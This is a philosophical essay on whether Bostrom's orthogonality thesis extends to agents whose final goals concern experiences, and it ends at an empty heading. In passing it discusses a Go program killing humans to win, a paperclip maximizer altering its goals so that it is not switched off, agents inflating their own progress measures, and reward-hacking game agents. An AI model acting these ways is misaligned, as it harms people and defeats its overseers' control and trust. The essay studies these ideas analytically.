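# The orthogonality thesis and goals about experience: whether an agent can coherently want particular mental states to exist

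## Final goals and goals about experience

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "final goal" to mean something an agent wants for its own sake, and "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His examples include an artificial intelligence that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that calculates decimal places of pi indefinitely, and one that makes as many paperclips as it can.

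Unlike these goals, many human goals concern what someone feels. Parents want their children to be happy, and a person who gives money to a hospice may want only that some strangers have less pain. It is harder to say whether "any final goal" includes goals of this type. Grains of sand are easy to point to and count, but philosophers still disagree about what an experience is, and a few deny that experiences exist in the way they seem to. Some people also suspect that an agent who really knew what agony is like would have to be against it, while nobody suspects that knowing what paperclips are would force an agent to be for or against them.

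### Final and instrumental goals

Andrew Lee's *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?* (2018) gives money as an example of something valuable only as a means, and pleasure as a plausible example of something valuable for its own sake. Goals can be divided in the same way: an agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final one. A woman who takes a second job to pay for a visit to her sister has two instrumental goals, the job and the money, and probably a final goal involving her sister.

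Repeatedly asking what an instrumental goal is for can lead to a final goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses the example of helping people in need. Helping is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it gives them pleasure. Someone then asked what is good about pleasure may only be able to answer that it just is.

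Both works are about what is good, however, whereas a final goal is what somebody wants. A man may want a lawn without daisies for no further reason, and nobody has to agree that such lawns have any value. The same thing can also be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Humans often want to survive for its own sake, as Bostrom observes, whereas an artificial agent might care about its survival only as a means to its other goals.

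### Preferences and utility functions

Agents usually have to act without knowing how things will turn out. Decision theorists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent prefers options with higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella has a utility of 5, being wet has 0, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4, so the walker takes it.

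If the numbers are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order but now leaves the umbrella behind, because leaving it is worth (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 8) = 4.4 and taking it is worth 4. The numbers therefore represent the strength of the walker's preferences as well as their order. Only the scale is arbitrary, so the walker could double every number and add seven without changing any choice.

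The word "utility" can be misleading here, because Bentham and Mill used it for pleasure or happiness and many readers still understand it that way. Contemporary decision theorists typically use it for preference alone, so a higher utility means only that the agent prefers that outcome. The agent need not enjoy the outcome or even witness it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a parent who would rather die than let his child die, and a utility function can represent that preference as easily as a preference for dry clothes. It could also rank outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, or by the amount of pain that strangers feel.

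### Experience and valence

A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. That phrase is not much help at first, and Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, prefers to explain the idea with examples. Phenomenally conscious states include the pain of a headache, the taste of a drink, the tune of "Happy Birthday" imagined silently, the fear of a near-accident on the road, and dreams. Fingernail growth is not phenomenally conscious, and neither are some mental states. Someone about to read a novel is ready to answer "twenty-four" if asked what six times four is, but there is nothing it is like to have that readiness. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature that the first group of examples shares and the others lack. Schwitzgebel adds that his definition works only if the concept is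 not empty, broken or a hodgepodge.

Philosophers also use "conscious" in another sense. In Ned Block's terminology, which Kriegel adopts in *The Value of Consciousness*, a state is access-conscious when it influences information processing across many parts of the cognitive system. An engineer might establish that a computer program has access-conscious states and still wonder whether there is anything it is like to be the program. From here on, "experience" always means phenomenal consciousness.

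Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. In Lee's examples, the pleasure of eating sushi has positive valence and a stomachache has negative valence. Some experiences seem to have none, and he suggests a slight brightness, a low rumble, saltiness and a bare sensation of touch as examples. He distinguishes valence from value, although he assumes for the sake of discussion that pleasant experiences are good and unpleasant ones bad. The distinction is important for goals. Agony is unpleasant by definition. Nearly everyone accepts the further claim that it is bad, but it does not follow from this alone that any agent who knows it is bad will want less of it.

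### Four agents with experience-focused goals

An experience-focused goal is a final goal for certain experiences to exist, or not to exist, in the agent itself or in anyone. Four imaginary agents illustrate the range of such goals.

The bliss agent wants as much bliss as possible in the universe, no matter who experiences it. Turning this goal into a utility function requires deciding how an hour of mild bliss compares with a minute of intense bliss, and whether two blissful creatures count for twice as much as one. Different answers give different bliss agents. The goal resembles hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. But hedonism is a theory about value, and the agent can want bliss without holding any such theory.

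The agony agent wants agony to exist, whereas the usual kind of sadist hurts people because he enjoys it. If a sadist would be just as content with a pill that gave him the same enjoyment, then his victims' suffering was an instrumental goal. The agony agent would refuse the pill, because its final goal is the agony itself. It might be content with a single instance of agony somewhere, or it might want as much as possible, and these are also different utility functions.

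David Lewis imagined a madman who sometimes feels pain as other people do but has no motivation to get rid of it. In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss change the story so that the madman pursues pain although he feels averse to it, and avoids pleasure although he feels attracted to it. They regard this as coherently conceivable, and conclude that how an experience feels is distinct from what it motivates a person to do. This madman resembles the agony agent, but he pursues only his own pain.

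The red agent wants experiences of red to exist, although they are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A planet covered in red paint would not count towards its goal if nobody saw it, but a dreamer's experience of red would count fully. Because the goal doesn't involve valence, the badness of suffering can't explain whatever makes it strange. Lee observes that many people would prefer a universe full of light to a completely dark one, but few would claim that light is valuable for its own sake. Similarly, the red agent may prefer that experiences of red exist without judging them valuable. A variant of the agent would care about consciousness of any kind. The difference between the two agents corresponds to Kriegel's distinction between the value of particular kinds of consciousness and the value of consciousness as such.

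The egoist cares only about its own future experiences. Most people are partly like this. Bostrom quotes an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* of a hedonist who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those on future Tuesdays, and who would therefore choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and says only that such a man could still be excellent at planning. The egoist differs from the other agents because its goal refers to the agent itself. Unlike the bliss agent, which only has to know that there is bliss, the egoist has to know which future experiences will be its own. The answer is far from obvious for software that can make exact duplicates of itself.

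### What a goal is about and what its owner feels

The content of a goal is distinct from the state of the agent that has it, so having a goal about feelings does not by itself imply having feelings. An anaesthetist works to prevent pain and may feel nothing in particular while doing so. A keen stamp collector is delighted by a rare stamp, but he wants the stamp itself and probably would not accept the delight as a substitute.

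An agent with no feelings might have goals about the feelings of others, and an agent with a rich emotional life might aim to make paperclips. Smithies and Weiss allow for the first kind of agent when they describe an "affective zombie", a creature that has no affective experience but whose internal states motivate it in exactly the same way ours motivate us. Such a zombie could be a bliss agent or an agony agent. But if it had no experiences of any kind, it could hardly gain anything as an egoist, since it would have no experiences of its own to care about.

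According to Smithies and Weiss, a desire gives its owner a reason to act only because it is a disposition to have feelings, such as attraction to the thing desired. The zombie would then have motivation but no reasons of this kind, and arguably no desires in the full sense. Bostrom uses "goal" in a less demanding sense that covers even systems so alien that nothing in them clearly works like a human belief or desire, as long as they pursue something effectively. Much of the disagreement about whether an agent without feelings could want there to be suffering comes from this difference in usage.

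### Three questions in the word "coherent"

Someone who doubts that an agent could coherently want agony, or the experience of red, to exist may doubt that the goal is consistent, that it is definite, or that it is intelligible. A goal can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

A preference is consistent if it does not conflict with the agent's other preferences, so that a utility function can represent them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that decision theory studies this kind of coherence among an agent's attitudes and sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. An agent's preferences can be inconsistent even when everyone understands its goals. Warren Quinn imagined a "self-torturer", a man wearing a device that sends electric current through his body at settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he may turn the dial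 up one step for $10,000, but he may never turn it back. Quinn assumes that the man cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so at every step he prefers the higher setting and the money. At 1000 he is in so much pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to be back at 0.

No utility function fits Quinn's self-torturer, although his goals of getting money and avoiding pain are ordinary. His weekly choices require each setting to get a higher number than the one before it, so setting 1000 must get a higher number than setting 0. His regret at the end requires setting 0 to get the higher number. The difficulty arises from the nature of experience, in which (if Quinn is right) differences too small to feel can add up to agony.

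A goal is intelligible if we can understand an agent as wanting it, and not merely as being disposed to bring it about. Smithies and Weiss discuss at length another of Quinn's examples, a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees to be off. He does not want to hear music, news or anything else. He will go into a room if he believes there are radios in it and stay out if he believes they are wired to explosives, so his behaviour is not a reflex. His preferences are consistent, because one could rank outcomes by the number of radios playing, and definite, because a radio is either on or off. But we have no sense of what he sees in turning radios on. Smithies and Weiss conclude that he has neither a reason nor a desire to do so.

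This verdict relies on an older standard from Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued, in a passage that *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) examines, that we can make sense of someone's wanting a thing only if we know what they see as desirable about it. Orthodox functionalists disagree. They hold that any state that combines with belief to produce action is a desire, so the radio man wants the radios on and there is nothing more to understand. Whichever view is right, roughly the same conclusion applies to the red agent, unless something about an experience of red makes it a more natural thing to want than a playing radio.

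A goal is definite if its terms pick something out, so that there is a fact about which outcomes satisfy it better. The agent may not know that fact, just as nobody knows how many grains of sand there are on Boracay, though there is a number. A person who wants there to be less suffering might have to decide whether to switch off a computer program that behaves as if it were in pain. The goal is intelligible and, as far as anyone can see, consistent. But Reducing Suffering's *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness*, an essay by a writer who shares the goal, likens the question whether such a program is really conscious to the question whether a rock that people eat from is really a table. One can learn everything about the rock and still have to decide whether to call it a table. If consciousness is like that, then in some cases there is no fact about whether switching off the program reduced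 suffering, and the person's goal leaves some outcomes unranked until somebody decides where to draw the line. The essay does not treat this as a reason to care less about suffering.

### Possible goals and held goals

A goal could be consistent, definite and intelligible without any agent holding it, so whether a goal makes sense is a separate question from whether a particular agent holds it. Bostrom remarks that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, they may need to be functionally integrated with how it makes decisions. A sentence about universal happiness in a company's mission statement does not give the company that goal if the company would have made all the same decisions without it.

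Behaviour can also mislead in the other direction. One nurse may relieve pain all day because she wants to get rid of pain, and another because the hospital pays her, but on an ordinary shift they would look exactly alike. To tell them apart, one would have to see what each does when the wages stop.

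## What Bostrom's thesis claims and what it leaves open

### The claim and its qualifications

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. The orthogonality thesis claims that almost any level of intelligence could logically be combined with almost any final goal. He thinks people find this hard to accept because the only highly intelligent minds they have met are human, and human minds are all very similar. Even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, for all their apparent differences, had brains with nearly the same structure. An artificial agent with a different structure need not care about food, company or its reputation.

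The thesis concerns logical possibility, so it does not imply that anyone knows how to build an agent with a particular goal. It also concerns intelligence and not rationality, so a philosopher can accept it and still think it irrational to want agony. Parfit made a similar judgment when he called it irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays.

The words "more or less" in Bostrom's statement allow for a few exceptions. A very simple agent may not have enough memory for a complex goal. "As much bliss as possible" is short, but a goal that weighs every experience by its intensity, its length and the species of the creature having it would need more memory than a pocket calculator has. To have a goal at all, an agent may also need to integrate it with its decisions, which takes processing power.

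Finally, some goals would lead an agent that could modify itself to destroy its own intelligence. Bostrom's example is an urgent desire to be stupid. An egoist that wanted only to feel what a contented cow feels might have the same problem, if nothing much cleverer than a cow can feel that way. The bliss agent, the agony agent and the red agent avoid this problem because someone else's experiences would satisfy them.

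### Beliefs that motivate

David Hume thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. A man who believes that the kettle is boiling will get up only if he also wants something, such as tea. Hume thought this was also true of beliefs about what is good. If he was right, an agent could learn any number of facts about agony and still have no desire to prevent it. Greater intelligence would improve its beliefs without changing its final goals.

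Many philosophers disagree with Hume, and their view leads to what the Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) calls the motivating belief objection. If some true beliefs motivate whoever holds them, and more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, then a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain motives whatever goal it started with. The objection is strongest when combined with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, because a very intelligent agent could then be expected to discover those facts and act on them.

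Bostrom replies that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, and he describes three ways this could happen. In one, beliefs do motivate, but the agent also has a standing desire strong enough to override them. Something like this seems to happen when a smoker sincerely believes he ought to stop but keeps smoking. However, as Philosophical Disquisitions points out, a moral realist may answer that moral beliefs are the ones most likely to override desires. An agony agent of this kind would also not be quite as single-minded as the one in the original example, because it would want agony on balance but feel some pull in the other direction.

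Bostrom next suggests that an intelligent agent may lack the motivating beliefs. By intelligence he means being good at getting what one wants, and an agent might be good at that without ever forming a belief about what is good. Philosophical Disquisitions compares this with Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favors survival, not true belief. The comparison is controversial, but Bostrom needs only the possibility that an excellent planner could lack some particular beliefs.

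This reply is harder to defend for goals about experience than for paperclips. A paperclip maximizer could be ignorant about feelings, but the agony agent has to know what causes agony, how long it lasts and which creatures are capable of it. Anyone defending the reply must therefore say that an agent can know all of this without acquiring the belief, or whatever else, that would turn it against agony. Some philosophers think that is impossible, for reasons about suffering in particular rather than intelligence in general.

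Finally, Bostrom suggests that a very intelligent system might have nothing that clearly functions as a belief or a desire, so neither Hume's theory nor its rivals would apply to it. Philosophical Disquisitions calls such a system hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as functioning like a belief. Even if such a system is possible, followers of Anscombe would probably say that it produces agony without wanting it.

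### Armstrong's three steps

Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly. Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. In this version, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He concentrates on highly intelligent agents because one can always make an agent stupider. By his informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has ice cream among its goals.

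Armstrong starts with theoretical agents such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, and computable versions would need enormous resources. But Armstrong asks us to imagine that an agent like AIXI has some goal G and tries to design the best pursuer of G that could exist in the real world. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis for G has to say that this agent would fail, and that a whole human society would also fail, even if it were highly motivated and had a million years to try.

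Armstrong next considers machines that people might actually build, assuming they can build human-level artificial intelligence at all. Human goals vary a great deal, and his list includes those of saints, serial killers, foot-fetishists and conceptual artists. He thinks engineers could probably give a machine any goal that a person has ever had. They could then extend the range by altering the goals they had copied, for example by turning a mind devoted to saving lives into one devoted to making paperclips. They could also build an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate somebody else's plans.

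Goals about experience have good support at this step, since many people want strangers not to suffer. Armstrong also mentions the crowds who enjoyed public torture, although many of them may have wanted the enjoyment rather than the agony itself. An anti-agent set against a doctor would cause a lot of pain, but only because the doctor wanted to relieve it. If the doctor lost interest in pain and took up gardening, the anti-agent would try to ruin the garden instead.

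Armstrong's last step is about superhuman machines. If all such machines ended up with the same few goals, however they started off, a maker with some other goal G would try to prevent that and would have to fail every time. Armstrong also imagines an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions. A human-level machine with goal G could ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose whichever was best for G. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible would have to hold that nobody can build an Oracle.

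These steps differ in strength. Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely, not to have proved it, for machines that people could build. For those machines, he concludes only that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals extremely little.

### Goals that an agent can compute

Eliezer Yudkowsky separates a weak and a strong form of the thesis in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*. He imagines aliens offering us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and we would remember to eat and do useful research along the way. From this he infers the weak form, that some possible agent makes paperclips without payment, simply because it wants them. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, since pursuing paperclips for their own sake is no harder than pursuing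 them for money.

Both forms apply only to goals that are computationally tractable, which means roughly that an agent with realistic resources can work out which actions serve them. Arbital's example of an intractable goal is wanting a standard scrambling function to output zero as often as possible when applied to a digital description of the whole universe's quantum state. Nobody could work out how to earn the aliens' money by doing that, and nobody could earn it by making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong, by contrast, thinks an agent could well have an impossible goal, such as disproving a basic law of logic. It would then spend its time looking for a contradiction in logic, as mathematicians occasionally have.

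The strong form is controversial even among people who worry about artificial intelligence. In the comments on Arbital, the researcher Paul Christiano calls 99 per cent confidence in the thesis far too high. The article reports that he suspects perhaps only some goals can remain stable in a powerful agent that examines and retrains itself. Goals about the agent's own sensory data might be among them, because the retraining process could check those directly. If he is right, the bliss agent's goal may not remain stable, since other creatures' bliss isn't part of its sensory data. The weak form could still be true, because it requires only that some design works, however awkwardly.

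### From paperclips to experiences

Suppose the aliens offered us a million dollars for every hour of bliss we produced. We would have some idea of how to begin, perhaps with food, medicine and music, but we would soon want to ask them whether contentment counts, and whether chickens or computer programs do. If they paid for paperclips instead, we could agree on a definition and start making them.

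The argument for orthogonality can still be applied to experience. Let M be a kind of mental state, such as bliss, agony or an experience of red.

1. An intelligent agent can predict what would happen if it carried out each of its possible plans, because skill at prediction is part of what "intelligence" means here.
2. If the agent can estimate how many states of kind M each outcome would contain, it can also calculate an expected number for each plan, in the way that the walker calculated the expected utility of leaving the umbrella at home.
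3. The agent can then carry out the plan with the highest expected number.
4. So an agent can steer the world towards M, using all the intelligence that went into its predictions.

The agent chooses the plan π that maximises the sum of P(w | π) × N(w) over all outcomes w. P(w | π) is the probability of outcome w if the agent follows plan π, and N(w) is the number of states of kind M in that outcome. An agent that cared about intensity or duration would replace N(w) with a weighted total.

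The red agent, for example, might be choosing between opening a gallery of red paintings and posting red cards to 600 people. If the gallery opens, 1,000 people will visit it, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the town council will refuse permission. Counting one experience per person, the expected number of experiences is (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 1,000) = 500 for the gallery and 600 for the cards, so the red agent posts the cards. An agent that wanted as few experiences of red as possible could make the same calculation and, if it had to choose one of the two, would try to open the gallery because its expected number is lower.

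The argument doesn't depend on whether M is good or bad, or on whether the agent has ever been in a state of kind M, so if it works for bliss, it also works for agony. But it relies on two premises that are easy to overlook.

One premise is that M is definite, because otherwise N(w) does not stand for anything. The other is that the agent can estimate M, so that its estimates tend to be higher when there is more of it. These estimates can be rough, just as patients' ratings of their pain out of ten are imprecise but good enough to show that morphine relieves pain. However, if the agent's estimates went up whenever people smiled, whether or not they were happy, it would be pursuing smiles. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, repeats Yudkowsky's warning that a machine with this goal might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

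Either premise can be true without the other. There may be a fact about whether a particular lobster cooked in 1850 felt pain, although no evidence will ever reveal it. Conversely, an agent might have a reliable test for bliss in human brains even if there were no fact about whether similar activity in a computer was bliss.

The orthogonality thesis does not supply these premises. Armstrong argues that any "measurable" goal can be paired with a reward signal, but in a footnote he sets aside the symbol grounding problem, which is roughly how symbols inside a system come to refer to things outside it. Arbital's tractability condition presupposes that the agent can evaluate outcomes. These simplifications are reasonable for goals about paperclips, but for goals about experiences they leave out most of what is in dispute. If "bliss" turned out to refer to nothing definite, that would not refute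 the thesis, but the thesis would give no reason to think the bliss agent is possible.

The concept of a paperclip is less simple than it looks. Petersen asks whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether anything counts once there is no paper left to clip. A programmer could settle these questions by choosing a definition, and the result would still be a good goal about small metal objects. But if she defined bliss as a certain pattern of electrical activity, she could be wrong, and the agent might then fill the universe with that pattern without making anyone happy.

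### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Other objections have nothing to do with experience. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who worry about superintelligent machines use "intelligence" in two ways. They mean general intelligence, which covers virtually everything humans can think about, when they say that such a machine would escape human control, but only instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal, when they say that it could have any goal. But humans can reflect on and revise their goals, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do this too.

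To illustrate the problem, Müller and Cannon describe a superintelligent program that plays the board game Go. In the usual story, the program can realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never realises that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why its insight should stop there, and suspect that the limit is arbitrary.

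Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that the program could reflect on its goals. But to decide whether another goal would be better, it needs a standard of comparison, and the standard it has is its present goal. If the agony agent considered becoming a bliss agent, it would choose whichever option led to more agony, so it would normally keep its goal.

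Häggström also distinguishes between being able to consider a thought and having to accept it. A superintelligent program could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and would reject the idea because it is false. It could also consider whether killing all humans has "negative utility". If this means that the program would win fewer games, it is false, all else being equal. If it means that the world would contain less pleasure minus suffering, the program may well agree and carry on anyway, because it cares about winning at Go.

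Müller and Cannon list several thoughts that the program supposedly cannot have, including that stabbing a human hurts them and should therefore be avoided. The agony agent would need to accept that stabbing hurts, because it depends on such predictions to get what it wants. It would lack only the conclusion that stabbing should be avoided.

Häggström concedes that his defence is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. It would also fail if three controversial claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and that learning them compels an agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out.

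In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that even the last of these claims is less of a threat than it appears. Philosophers who say that moral judgements always motivate usually accept that someone could write excellent papers on ethics and not care about acting morally. They deny only that this person makes genuine moral judgements. Similarly, a superintelligence that could explain perfectly why killing is wrong but killed everybody anyway would not count as having judged that killing is wrong, which Dung observes is not comforting.

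For experience-focused goals, the dispute matters less than it may seem. Müller and Cannon attack an argument about the danger of superintelligence, but they accept that the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, which is the kind that Bostrom's thesis and the four-step argument about M concern. They also give a reason to wonder whether an agent with much broader abilities would keep an experience-focused goal, and the answer depends on the moral questions that Häggström leaves open.

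### Learning what the goal is

Petersen believes that an agent might become ethical simply by working out what its goal means. He argues that goals such as making paperclips are vague and that programmers cannot settle every detail in advance, so a superintelligent agent will have to settle some of them itself. It can't do so by consulting a further goal, because that would be its real final goal. Petersen suggests that it would instead look for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together as well as they can.

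A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy and alter itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen thinks that the agent will see its human designers as predecessors in the same chain and will take their goals into account when it specifies its own. It will find no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's either, so it will look for coherence among all creatures' goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

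This argument applies especially well to the bliss agent and the agony agent. Petersen quotes Bostrom's remark that programming languages have no basic term for happiness, and they have none for agony either. An agent with either goal would probably have to learn a lot about what counts as happiness or agony.

But an agent can learn what a goal means without adopting anyone else's goals. A translator may ask a novelist what a sentence means without sharing the novelist's hope of winning a prize. Likewise, the agony agent could study its designers to find out what they meant by "agony" and then produce it, even in the designers themselves. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who tries to maximise suffering, so he doesn't rely on coherence alone. His argument depends heavily on the claim that an agent inherits its predecessors' goals. Yet many people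 use contraception even though they know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that promoted reproduction.

Petersen gives his conclusion a probability of about 30 per cent, and makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly in advance.

### Goals that refer to the agent

Armstrong admits that some goals are counterexamples to the thesis if it is taken literally. He mentions an agent that wants to be much less efficient, and another that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Such an agent could start out intelligent but would not stay that way for long. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, lists self-referential contradictions like these among four challenges to Bostrom's theory, and judges the criticisms far from conclusive. The usual reply is to exclude goals that refer to the agent's own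 intelligence, which removes only a small and unusual group.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a less peculiar problem. A paperclip maximizer might promise to look after its programmers if they leave it switched on. They would have no reason to believe it, because once it was safe it would gain nothing by keeping its word. It might therefore rewrite its utility function so that it really does care about them, and let them inspect the result. It would do this for the sake of paperclips, since it can't make any if they switch it off. Whether it thinks of this plan depends on its intelligence, so its intelligence and its final goal are not fully independent.

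However, an agent has a reason to do this only if other agents can observe its goals and are powerful enough to matter. Miller and colleagues conclude only that some goals and levels of intelligence are incompatible in some environments. An agent with no serious rivals could keep any goal. Among experience-focused goals, the agony agent's would be under the most pressure, because nearly everyone it met would object. Probably very few people would object to the red agent's goal.

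Miller and colleagues also discuss agents that tamper with their own measurements. A machine with an internal counter of its progress towards a goal might discover that it can raise the number directly. If it does so, then in their view its designers were mistaken about the goal, which was a high number all along. The same would be true of a supposed bliss agent that doctored its own estimates of how many creatures were happy. A real bliss agent would not do this, because it would predict that doctoring the estimates makes nobody happier.

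### Imagining and building

Philosophical Disquisitions introduces the paperclip maximizer by suggesting that we can simply imagine a machine that has the goal of maximizing paperclips and is exceptionally good at pursuing it. We probably can, but this is weak evidence that such a machine is possible. We can also imagine a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, although there is no largest prime number.

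Arbital discusses a similar objection, that the arguments for orthogonality prove too much. The vastness of the space of possible minds may suggest that some mind in it must want paperclips above all, but one could argue in the same way that some highly intelligent mind in it believes that 2 + 2 = 5. The article accepts that the two arguments are about equally good. To someone who finds the paperclip maximizer bizarre, the size of the space shows at most that paperclip maximizers exist somewhere in it, perhaps with crippling defects.

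Other arguments do distinguish the two cases. Bad arithmetic would interfere with almost anything a mind tried to do, whereas an agent that wants paperclips can be as good at science as anyone else, since it understands that science will lead to more paperclips. Mathematical descriptions of ideal agents also let one choose any utility function, but they don't let one choose what two and two add up to.

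Dung adds evidence from existing machines. In reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards and gradually changes to get more of them. Programmers can train a program this way to maximise almost any reward function, provided the rewards are not too rare. Sometimes they choose the function badly, and the program becomes very skilled at something pointless, such as moving in circles forever in a video game because this earns points. Dung leaves open whether a superintelligence's much broader abilities could also develop under any reward function. Still, these programs are better evidence than imagination, because they exist and their skill does not depend on having sensible goals.

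There is no equally direct evidence for the bliss agent. A game already has a score, so programmers can easily reward a program for points. To reward a program for bliss, they would first need a way to detect bliss, and someone who finds the bliss agent easy to imagine has probably left out this step.

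## Whether wanting an experience can be consistent and intelligible

### Four conditions on preferences

Preferences are consistent if a utility function can represent them. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (second edition, 1947), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this is possible for an agent that compares gambles as well as definite outcomes. In the usual modern version of their theorem, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences if and only if they meet four conditions, called axioms.

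Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. Continuity requires that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it finds some gamble between X and Z exactly as good as getting Y for certain. Independence requires that if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that includes X as a prize to the same gamble with Y in its place.

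These axioms restrict the pattern of the agent's preferences, but X, Y and Z can be anything at all. Suppose that world A contains ten minutes of bliss, world C contains ten minutes of agony, and world B contains neither. An agony agent that also dislikes bliss might have this utility function:

u(w) = minutes of agony in w − minutes of bliss in w

Then u(A) = −10, u(B) = 0 and u(C) = 10, so the agent prefers C to B and B to A. An even gamble on A and C is worth (0.5 × −10) + (0.5 × 10) = 0, so the agent is indifferent between that gamble and getting B for certain.

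The agent's preferences are complete and transitive because every world is assigned a number, and numbers are ordered. Continuity requires a gamble on A and C that the agent values the same as B, and the even gamble meets this requirement. To check independence, suppose a coin toss gives the agent A on tails and, on heads, whichever of B or C it chose beforehand. Choosing C is worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −10) = 0, and choosing B is worth (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × −10) = −5, so the agent still prefers C. More generally, if the agent gets X or Y with probability p and otherwise gets Z, the two gambles differ in value by p × (u(X) − u(Y)), which doesn't depend on Z.

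A quicker argument also shows that the axioms cannot exclude this agent. If a benevolent agent satisfies all four axioms, so does an agent with exactly the opposite preferences. A complete and transitive ranking remains complete and transitive when reversed, and the other two axioms still hold. So if the axioms alone showed that wanting agony is inconsistent, they would also show that wanting bliss is inconsistent.

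Some goals about experience break the axioms. A person might like mild pleasures but refuse any risk of agony, however tiny, to get one. She then prefers having neither to every gamble between the pleasure and the agony, which violates continuity. Many people are drawn to this view when they think about torture, but most of them accept a small risk of an agonising crash when they drive to a restaurant.

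But the axioms are easier to satisfy than they look, because whether preferences satisfy them depends on how one describes the options. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome imagines a man, Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to visiting Rome, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, but they aren't if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

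This is a reasonable thing to say about Maurice, but one could excuse any choices in the same way. Broome concludes that there must be some limit on which differences between outcomes a rational agent may care about. Such a limit would concern what an agent wants, and the axioms don't provide one. Consistency is therefore a weak test, and passing it counts only slightly in the agony agent's favor.

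### Experiences that are hard to aim at

Henry Sidgwick described what he called the paradox of hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). People who are too intent on pleasure tend to get less of it, because many pleasures come only to those who care about something else. Someone who plays chess only for the thrill, and doesn't care who wins, will probably find some games dull.

The difficulty of getting pleasure by straining after it is a problem with the hedonist's method, not with what the hedonist wants. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep usually stays awake, but the desire to sleep doesn't contradict itself. Sidgwick thought that hedonists who knew about the difficulty could manage it by letting themselves become absorbed in other things. An agent that predicts well would foresee that straining after pleasure doesn't work and would assign such plans a low expected utility.

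The paradox is mainly a problem for an agent that seeks its own pleasure. The bliss agent can give other people chess sets, and they can enjoy the game because they care about winning. An agent that wanted to be in agony itself might have the opposite problem, because its pleasure at making progress might disrupt the agony.

### How much bliss there is

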